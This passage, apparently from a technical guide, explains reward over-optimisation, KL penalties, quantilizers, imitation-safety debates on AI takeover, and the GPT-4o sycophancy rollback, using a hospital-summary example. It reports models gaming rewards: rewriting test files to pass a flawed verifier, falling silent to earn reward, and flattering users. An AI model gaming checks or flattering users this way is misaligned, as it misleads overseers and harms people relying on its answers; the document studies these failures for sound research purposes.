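| 0.1 | 98% | 0.3% | 35% |

At β = 0.25, preference training would leave the benchmark average unchanged, even though users would get far more false agreement on a third of the questions and far less on the others. Real gaps vary in size and wouldn't cancel exactly. But the published averages can't show whether something similar happened, so a team should report results separately for the questions on which its reward favoured agreement.

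The theorem also describes the best policy for each question separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one kind of question can change its behaviour on another kind that the reward never scored. This may be why OLMo 3 became more agreeable about opinions during a stage meant to reward checkable answers, though Yang and colleagues didn't establish the cause. Even if the reward shows no bias on the matched answers, the trained policy may still favour pleasing ones, so the team needs to test the policy again after training.

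Demonstrations need the same test, because SFT can teach a model to agree with users even without a reward. The team can search its examples for users who state something false and count how often the demonstrated reply corrects them. If there are few such examples, the model has learned little from SFT about how to respond to a mistaken user, and the team should write more. It should also find out whether a person or another model wrote the replies. Then it can measure how often the SFT model agrees with mistakes, since Shapira and colleagues' penalty would preserve that rate.

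The test may show that the reward is better than the demonstrations. Preference training made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 each more than five points less likely to abandon a correct answer than their SFT versions. Suppose the hospital's clerks, wanting to be kind, tend to reply "No problem, see you then" to patients who have the wrong date, and the reward scores a polite correction higher. The reward should overrule the clerks here, because a model held close to their examples by a penalty would keep letting patients come on the wrong day.

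## Limiting how far training may move from the examples

It may be right to let a reward overrule the clerks about wrong dates, but the reward may still be wrong about other things, and those errors matter more the longer training continues. Developers therefore try to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, to avoid the over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues saw in their summaries. This raises the questions of how much movement is safe and whether distance is the right thing to limit.

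### Where true quality peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline in detail. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

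They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. Best-of-n doesn't change the network, but it does change which responses come out, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. (With natural logs, the unit is the nat.)

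With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The numbers a and b come from fitting each curve to the data. Roughly, a is how fast quality rises at first, and b is how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. Gao and colleagues call these numbers α and β, but β here always means the weight on the KL penalty.

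The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. The gain falls to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL of the peak. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, quality peaks at a KL of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and returns to its starting level at a KL of 25, which would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning, however, can cover large distances by running longer. On the reinforcement learning curve, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

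Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same spread, half of every gain in the proxy's score would be a gain in true quality, so true quality would keep rising.

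Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A KL penalty didn't change the gold score at any given distance from the start, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Their design also can't detect mistakes that the judges make, such as favoring flattery, because the gold model is right by definition.

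Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality judged by GPT-4.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They assume that the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL of K can then gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. Minimizing this bound over t gives a ceiling of σ√(2K).

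The comparison data also put a ceiling on the gain, because a policy can do no better than the best relevant response in them. If there are M comparisons and a fraction p of their responses are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the two ceilings applies, so the KL allowance should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 3,000 relevant comparisons to 30,000 justifies only about 2.3 more nats and raises the greatest possible gain by about 12%.

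Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted square root of log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, although a plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They used no human judges and trained no policies, relying instead on best-of-n and reweighting existing samples. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL for the same improvement, so a team can use the rate of growth from this work but not a specific KL limit. It still has to find its own peak by having people judge samples during training.

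### Harmful changes can be cheap

KL divergence depends on how unlikely the policy's tokens were under the reference policy, not on how they affect the patient. Suppose the SFT model writes "14 May" correctly 95% of the time and "15 May" the other 5%. A policy that always writes the wrong date diverges from the SFT model by log 20, or about 3 nats. A policy that keeps the right date but rewords ten harmless phrases, each in a way the SFT model would choose one time in five, diverges by about 16 nats. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts 0.3 from the reward for the wrong date and 1.6 for the harmless rewording.

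Average KL hides large changes that affect only a few prompts. Suppose the SFT model names the clinic in one of every 1,000 summaries, and reward training makes it name the clinic in every summary of an oncology letter. This adds about 6.9 nats of KL for each oncology letter. If oncology sends 2% of the letters, the average KL on the team's dashboard rises by only 0.14 nats.

The reference policy is also only a model of the clerks. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose no clerk would ever name the clinic, but the SFT model hasn't seen enough examples to rule this out and gives it a small probability. A policy identical to the SFT model then has zero KL from that model but infinite KL from the clerks.

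A stronger result has been proved for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the expert's behaviour and favours simple ones. In a situation unlike any in its examples, this imitator must give some probability to every simple rule the expert might follow from then on, including "do whatever earns the most reward". Reward training can switch the policy to that rule for a one-off penalty, which depends on how briefly the rule can be described, not on how long the policy follows it. More demonstrations help extremely slowly, because simple situations that nobody has met before keep turning up.

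Real networks are not ideal imitators, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, a language model. They trained it to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. They built in a hard limit on total KL for each 256-token conversation instead of using a penalty.

When training allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats from the original model, the policy learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student was scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent added almost no further KL. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the 10-nat policy's conversations to the original model's 15% of the time, and the 20-nat policy's 11% of the time. A KL of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour the original model would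 show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence.

In longer conversations with the same total KL allowance, silence was at least as common, even though the KL per token was lower. A team should therefore track KL per response or per conversation.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as a remedy. It keeps several plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model of the clerk gives short summaries a probability of 0.7 and long ones 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. The cautious imitator gives them 0.5 and 0.3, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks a clerk. If any plausible model gives naming the clinic zero probability, a policy with a finite KL from the imitator can't name it.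 If the imitator keeps an accurate model of the clerk, the policy's KL from the clerk is never larger than its KL from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues could not test this imitator because nobody yet knows how to compute it with a practical amount of computation.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

The ceiling of σ√(2K) depends on very high rewards being very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that as errors get larger, their probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

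Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives 1,000 points to a kind of garbled summary that the reference policy writes once in a million times. A policy that writes such summaries 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 10 points on average with a KL of 0.08. Suppose another kind of garbled summary is 100 times rarer and scores 10,000. A policy that writes this kind 0.1% of the time gains the same 10 points with a KL of about 0.01. With heavy-tailed errors, this pattern continues through ever rarer outputs with ever larger errors, so some policies can get as much reward as you like with almost no KL and no improvement in true quality.

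If the errors are instead light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors are probably related to quality.

They examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required a divergence of over 13 nats and raised the score by less than 0.03 points. This kind of failure therefore looks unlikely for those two models, though the result is little evidence about later ones. A bounded reward, such as a verifier's 0 or 1, rules out this failure but not ordinary reward hacking.

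### Capping every response

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that doesn't rely on averages. Her quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as what a clerk might write. It ranks the possibilities by reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, the hospital could draw 100 summaries from its SFT model, keep the ten with the highest scores and send one of those at random. Setting q to 1 gives plain imitation, and as q shrinks towards zero, the method approaches always choosing the highest-scoring summary the clerk might write.

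MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the guarantee that expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof is short. Write D(s) for the probability that the base distribution produces summary s, Q(s) for the quantilizer's probability, and h(s) for the harm. Keeping a tenth of the probability and scaling it back up to 1 makes no summary more than ten times as likely, so Q(s) ≤ D(s)/q, and

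Σ Q(s)·h(s) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(s)·h(s)

Suppose the harm is 1 if a summary names the clinic and 0 otherwise, and the base distribution names it once in 1,000 summaries. At q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, or one summary in 100. It reaches that limit only if every summary that names the clinic is in the top tenth, which is quite possible when the judges like extra information. If naming the clinic doesn't affect the reward, the rate stays at one in 1,000.

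A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL of at most log 10, or 2.3 nats. Another policy with the same KL could name the clinic in about 43% of summaries, because KL limits only the average change, while the quantilizer limits how much more likely each response can become. Best-of-n has a similar limit, since it can make a response at most n times as likely. Best-of-10 is therefore as safe as q = 0.1 on this measure, but the 1,400 samples in the earlier example would allow a 1,400-fold increase, so the limit would give no protection against a one-in-1,000 harm.

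The guarantee assumes that harm is never negative. If some responses have hidden benefits, an average harm of 0.001 could consist of large harms and large benefits that nearly cancel, and the quantilizer might select only the harmful responses. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines other assumptions about the error. If the reward can understate a response's value without limit but overstate it only by a limited amount, either imitation or plain optimisation gives a better guarantee than quantilization. If the error is unlimited in both directions, only imitation gives a guarantee.

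The team must also measure the base rate in the SFT model, because the quantilizer samples from that model and the hospital's examples show only how rarely the clerks name a clinic. If an agent quantilizes each of five decisions separately at q = 0.1, the cap of 10 on each decision multiplies, and a harmful sequence could become 100,000 times as likely. The agent should therefore rank whole plans instead.

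Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. They beat reinforcement learning on all three, because reinforcement learning exploited the flaws. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Each quantilizer was a network trained on the best demonstrations, so it only approximated an ideal quantilizer.

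Google DeepMind's researchers wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that they don't expect quantilizers to be worth the lost performance, because quantilizers restrict everything a system does. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. That is a fair objection, but the hospital can decide in advance how much added risk to accept for better summaries. A tenfold increase in the chance of harm may be well worth accepting if the chance starts at one in a billion, but may not be if it starts at one in 1,000.

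### Is copying the safest limit?

Reward training searches for responses that score well, including ones the judges score well by mistake. SFT copies the clerks' errors but doesn't search for new ways to fool the judges, which is the main safety argument for imitation.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the argument to the most extreme risk, that an AI gains total control over humanity and then lets people die out. No human has ever gained such control, so an AI that did this would be a very poor and easily recognised imitation of one. Training that makes a model harder to tell from a person therefore pushes it away from that outcome.

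*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* replies that people plan, so a good enough imitator of their decisions may learn a planning process of its own. Others fear that a process inside the imitator would seize resources in the outside world to make its predictions more accurate. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a process would only ever have affected the computation it was part of, so the simplest account of the effects of its choices would not include the outside world, and it would have no reason to act there. The dispute concerns systems far more capable than a summariser, and neither side claims that a summariser trained by imitation will get the date right.

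In *Against mimicry*, published on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts much of the appeal of copying, because an AI that only does what its user would do won't devise an elaborate plot unless the user would. He also thinks that imitating a person who has an AI's help would answer the obvious objection that people are bad at many tasks.

His main objection is that machines often can't do a task the way a person does. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Its KL from the person is then log 20, or about 3 nats. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, which the person never does, the KL is infinite.

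The user therefore wants something the demonstrator never did. Christiano suggests going back to maximising either the outcome or a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. He recognises that this brings back the search for the rater's mistakes, and he still thinks it is worth trying to fix direct imitation.

### Rewarding answers that are correct and look like the expert's

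A verifier would solve the robot's problem, because knocking the blocks over would earn nothing however human it looked. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a verifier with demonstrations in a method called VARL. It trains two networks together. The policy writes responses, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a response came from the demonstrations and not from the policy. The reward is

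R = V · D

where V is 1 if the response passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's estimate. As with Verma's multiplied reward, style therefore counts only when the answer is correct.

The discriminator keeps learning as the policy changes. Suppose 90% of human bug fixes are small edits, while the policy makes small edits in 30% of its correct fixes and rewrites the program in the rest. An ideal discriminator scores a small edit 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 and a rewrite 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125, so training favours small edits. If the policy overshoots to 99% small edits, they score 0.48 and rewrites score 0.91. The reward therefore pushes the policy towards the human mixture, where both score 0.5, rather than towards a single style.

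Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks and compared it with reinforcement learning on the verifier's reward alone.

| Task | Result with VARL | Result with the verifier's reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python programs | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as people's | Similar gains, but it rewrote programs from scratch |
| Writing stories | Win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22% | Slightly more wins, but over half the stories were ominous, against 10% of human ones |
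| Arithmetic puzzles with a flawed verifier | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with hacking at about 1% | Hacking in over 96% of cases, even with a KL penalty |

The bug-fixing prompt for every model included an instruction not to rewrite everything, but that alone wasn't enough. Training on the discriminator's reward alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. For stories, another language model acted as the verifier, and a stronger one from a different company judged the final results. A 22% win rate means the human story won most of the time.

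In the arithmetic task, the model had to return a solution and an unchanged test file, but the verifier ran whichever test file it returned, so the model could pass by rewriting the tests. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated this way. VARL's hacking rate rose briefly around step 30 and then fell almost to zero, probably because the policy was cheating more often than the demonstrations did and the discriminator learned to treat cheating as a sign of the policy's output.

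Damani and colleagues say the KL penalty failed because it works token by token, whereas cheating is a property of the whole answer. This explanation is incomplete, because the token penalties add up to the KL for the whole answer. The penalty's size probably matters more. The largest β they tried was 0.01. If the SFT model cheated as often as its examples did, always cheating would add 2.3 nats of KL, a penalty of only 0.023 against a reward of 1. Cancelling the reward would take a β of about 0.43. But that β would also cancel about 70% of the reward when the model went from honestly solving a puzzle one time in five to solving it every time. The experiment is therefore good evidence against weak KL penalties, and the arithmetic suggests that strong ones would have discouraged honest improvement.

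Training two networks against each other tends to be unstable. Damani and colleagues reduced the instability through engineering but did not eliminate it. The method also needs a verifier and a fair number of demonstrations. The researchers used between 15,000 and 25,000 training examples per task and left smaller datasets and noisier verifiers to future work.

The team must also choose what to show the discriminator. When Damani and colleagues showed it whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down. Training was steadier when they showed it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. For code, they showed it only the finished files, without the model's reasoning.

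For the hospital, what the discriminator sees would determine which of the clerks' habits are treated as rules. If it sees whole summaries, VARL would preserve the unwritten rule about clinic names, but it would also suppress the apology that most judges liked. The team could remove apologies from the discriminator's input once a clerk confirms that leaving them out is only a habit.

### Following a teacher only where it helps

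Developers can also decide at each step how closely to follow an expert. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answer, and a stronger teacher model gives a probability for each token the student chose. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. This gives the student detailed corrections on its own work.

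A correction that suits the teacher can still hurt the student. Suppose the student is halfway through a problem and equally likely to try algebra or trial and error, while the teacher would choose algebra 90% of the time. The student reaches the right answer 20% of the time with algebra and 60% of the time with trial and error, so its overall success rate is 40%. If it copies the teacher's preference but still finishes the problem itself, its success rate falls to 24%.

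Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, give the general condition. Let A be the log of the teacher's probability for a step divided by the student's, and Q the student's chance of success after taking that step. A small move towards the teacher changes the student's expected reward at the rate

Cov(A, Q)

where the covariance is over the steps the student might take. The student should follow the teacher where this is positive, meaning that the teacher tends to favour steps the student can finish, and should not where it is negative. In the example it is about −0.22.

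Nobody knows Q for every step, so Xu and colleagues use the final result as a rough guide. If the student's answer passes the check, they give more weight to the teacher's encouragement and less to its discouragement. If the answer fails, they do the reverse. They then rescale the weights to keep the total correction for each answer the same. The method never discards a correction, which is sensible because a failed answer usually contains many good steps. The method only approximates the rule, and it improves on ordinary distillation only if the corrections that gain weight tend to be the more useful ones.

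The method beat ordinary on-policy distillation on seven mathematics benchmarks, by an average of 3.5 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 2.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter student. The average gain on code was 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues made the reweighting so gentle that a typical disagreement changes a correction's weight by only about 0.05% before rescaling. Most of the effect must therefore come from the few tokens where teacher and student disagree far more than usual.

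### Choosing a limit

These methods protect different things, and most need something that a team may not have.

| Method | What it protects | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the peak | Quality, as far as the judges can see it | Fresh human judgments during training |
| KL penalty | The reference policy's usual wording, and anything to which it gives zero probability | A good reference policy and a suitable β |
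| Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator | Anything that a plausible model of the expert rules out | An expert on call, and an algorithm that doesn't exist yet |
| Quantilizer or best-of-n | A cap on any harm, at 1/q or n times the base rate | A base model with a measured, very low rate of harm |
| VARL | The features of the demonstrations that the team selects | A verifier and thousands of demonstrations |
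| Xu and colleagues' reweighting | Approaches that already work for the student | A verifier and a stronger model whose token probabilities are available |

A team can combine several of these methods. The hospital could train with a modest KL penalty, have clerks judge samples every few hundred steps, and draw no more than ten summaries per letter when choosing the best. These general limits are meant to protect rules that no clerk has thought to mention. Once a clerk has explained about locked phones, a filter that rejects any summary naming a clinic will protect that rule better than any limit on distance from the examples.

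## Deciding whether a departure should stand

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update had done well on OpenAI's measurements but had bothered some of its expert testers, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release it in unusual detail.

OpenAI trained the update in the usual order, with SFT on replies from people and existing models, then RL on a mix of rewards. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially judged that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

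Before launch, the update generally scored well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

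OpenAI went with the users' reactions. It began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

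OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and gave hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to publish known limitations with each update.

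### Which evidence was independent

OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The update had been trained on thumbs ratings, so a good A/B result partly confirmed that the training had worked, but not that users were getting better advice. The offline evaluations didn't depend on the ratings, but they didn't measure the behaviour that went wrong. Only the testers' unease was both independent of the ratings and related to that behaviour.

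Willison (2025), in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That is persuasive in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar concerns about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers complain about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. A complaint then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to about 23%, which is high enough to take seriously but doesn't justify cancelling every update that testers complain about.

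OpenAI describes a choice between launching and withholding the update, but it could also have delayed it for a few days, asked the testers which conversations had bothered them, and built a test from those. The matched-answer test for sycophancy would have been an obvious candidate.

### From two models to a decision

A team can plan for this kind of disagreement before it has a release date to defend. For the hospital, a reasonable order would be:

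1. Collect the prompts on which the reward-trained and SFT models differ most. Run both on several thousand real letters and questions, and rank the new model's answers by how unlikely the SFT model would have been to give them. Add every case where the two answers contain different dates, names or instructions, because these can differ by a single token. Add a random sample too.
2. Sort the differences by what could settle them. The letter settles a date, and a hospital rule settles whether a text may name the clinic. Only patients' later behaviour settles whether an apology distracts them. Where only taste is at stake, the people who will read the text usually have the better claim.
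3. Have experts judge the differences blind, with the source documents and enough time to read them.
4. Score both models on a measure that training never used.
5. Compare people's first impressions with what happened to them later.
6. Run a trial that the team can reverse, on a small share of patients.

The trial comes last because it is the only step that exposes patients to the new model. The team should write down in advance what result would lead it to accept the change and what would end the trial early.

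In the third step, experts should say which response is better and, separately, whether they would block the new one. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked doctors about drug doses this way in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous. For some prompts, the experts should also write their own answer before seeing either model's, because the SFT model may imitate them poorly.

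A small trial can't rule out rare harm. If a fault appears once in 10,000 texts, the hospital needs to send about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 50 trial texts a day, that takes 600 days. Rolling back the model also can't undo a missed appointment, or anything a user did during the weekend when ChatGPT was encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, so even a few days exposed many people.

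### Ratings before and after the consequences

A shopping experiment shows why the fifth step matters. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to advise customers who couldn't see all of a product's features. For instance, a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution might have to ask whether a given set had it.

One assistant learned from ratings given right after each conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a language model had simulated what the customer did next and how it turned out, which the judge took into account. Language models played the customers and judges throughout training. Afterward, 200 people tried one of the two assistants across ten shopping scenarios. They rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and then rated the service again.

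| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 if the customer buys something that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 if they buy nothing, and up to 1 if they buy something suitable. A suitable purchase scores higher the closer its price is to that of the cheapest suitable option. A team that had only the first row would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. The first assistant's immediate ratings weren't significantly correlated with the benefit. In one example, it told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

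Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant's words can influence that prediction. To prevent this, Liang and colleagues leave the conversation out when they simulate how a purchase turns out. Describing a television too favourably might still persuade the customer to buy it, but it can't make the simulated television any better. They argue that this removes the incentive to exaggerate even if the simulator makes mistakes, because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said.

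The shopping outcome was a single fact that the researchers knew. Hospital outcomes are harder to simulate. A simulator that didn't account for texts showing on locked phones would rate a text naming the oncology clinic as a good outcome. Liang and colleagues also trained the second assistant on the same kind of outcome they later measured. Their human study therefore shows that the method achieved its aim, but it isn't an independent check for unexpected harm. If the hospital starts training on attendance, it will need another way to judge the release, such as complaints or calls to the appointments desk.

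After the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help when bad advice has consequences that users notice, but less when users still enjoy being flattered after a month.

### A good average with a bad group inside it

The figures in this example are invented. The hospital has trained its chat assistant on a preference reward and collected 200 questions on which the new model and the SFT model give clearly different answers. Experienced clerks compare the answers blind, with the patient's letter in front of them.

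| Questions | Clerks favour the new model | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 118 of 200 | 59% | 52–66% |
| Patient was mistaken | 15 of 50 | 30% | 17–43% |
| All others | 103 of 150 | 69% | 61–76% |

The clerks usually preferred the old model's answer when patients were mistaken about something, such as the date of their appointment. If the team had only the top row, it would miss this and release the new model, because the interval lies above 50% and the judges were blinded and well informed.

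The team should accept the change for the other 150 questions. The clerks' preference there is clear, and a mistake does little damage, assuming that most of the differences concern completeness or wording. The team should refuse the change for mistaken patients, because the letter settles who was right. If the reply wrongly agrees with a patient, she comes on the wrong day, and clearer replies to other people don't make up for that.

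The overall figure was unlikely to reveal this because, at these rates, it would stay above 50% until mistaken patients made up about 48% of the sample. The hospital also can't use it to estimate how often patients will be better or worse off, because the team chose questions on which the models differed.

If the two models were equally good with mistaken patients, the new one would win 15 or fewer of 50 comparisons by luck about once in 300 attempts. That is convincing evidence of a real difference if the team chose this group before seeing the results. If the team instead searched 20 separate groups of 50 for the worst one, it had about a 6% chance of finding a result this bad by luck, and it should repeat the comparison on fresh questions.

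Accepting a change for some patients and refusing it for others takes some engineering, because the new model is a single network. The hospital could send every message about a date, time or place to the old model, or check the new model's replies against the appointments system before sending them. In the longer run, it could collect more comparisons in which the patient is mistaken, judged by people who can see the letters, and retrain.

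The team should test the retrained model on more than 50 new questions. If it beat the old model on 30 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate would run from 46% to 74%, so it could still be slightly worse. For dates, the team should also count wrong answers, because the retrained model could win half the comparisons even if both models were often wrong.

### When the trial itself could kill

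The hospital can try a new text message on a tenth of its patients, but trying a new drug-dosing policy in intensive care requires more caution, because a bad policy could kill people before anyone noticed the pattern.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors support circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Nobody knows the best balance between the two for a given patient. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to learn it from hospital records.

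The AI Clinician system sorted each patient's condition into one of 750 states every four hours and recorded which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses the doctors had given. From this it estimated how each combination tended to move patients between states, then computed the doses that should maximise survival at 90 days, rather than trying to reproduce the doctors' decisions. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given, and it would have kept patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

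Komorowski and colleagues estimated that following the system would be reliably better than what the doctors had done. They also found the fewest deaths among patients whose doses happened to match its recommendations. Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, went further and reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time.

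Survival is a far better reward than a thumbs-up. The difficulty was that nobody had treated a patient by following the system. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had explained the problem months earlier, using similar policies and the same database. (Three of the AI Clinician's creators were on that team too.)

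The usual method, importance sampling, estimates how a new policy would do by reweighting past patients. Each patient's weight is the product, over every treatment decision, of

probability of that dose under the new policy / probability of that dose under the doctors' policy

If the new policy recommends exactly one dose at each decision, a single disagreement makes the product zero. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time, only one patient in 8,192 would match it throughout a stay of 13 decisions, the average in the data. In Gottesman and colleagues' test set, an average of 25 of 3,855 patients counted towards the estimate for the learned policy, and they had unusually short stays.

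With so few patients, the estimates can be absurd. One version of the method ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above all others, because the patients who had received neither were healthier to begin with.

The pattern of deaths was no better as evidence. Gottesman and colleagues found that mortality was lowest when the actual dose matched their learned policy's recommendation, and rose as the gap between them grew. But they found similar patterns for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which is enough to produce this pattern. The AI Clinician's similar result is therefore weak support for its recommendations.

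They also noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had almost no examples of what happens without that treatment, and it rated the rarely tried option higher. An intensive-care doctor would object immediately, but the importance weights would not reveal the problem.

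Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made the same kind of criticism of the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors' treatment in the system's published results. They also argued that the evaluation largely ignored hard cases in which the system and the doctors disagreed. When they tried to reproduce the system, their version recommended nothing for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

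In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) objected that Jeter's team had used its own model on a small and different set of patients, and that nothing could be concluded from one patient. They had limited their own system to doses that doctors gave fairly often. They agreed that the no-drug score came from healthy patients, but argued that this bias couldn't explain the AI Clinician's score, since their system recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This is a reasonable answer to the specific charge, but the estimate still depends on the few patients whose treatment matched the system's recommendations. They also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device and needed testing on current patients.

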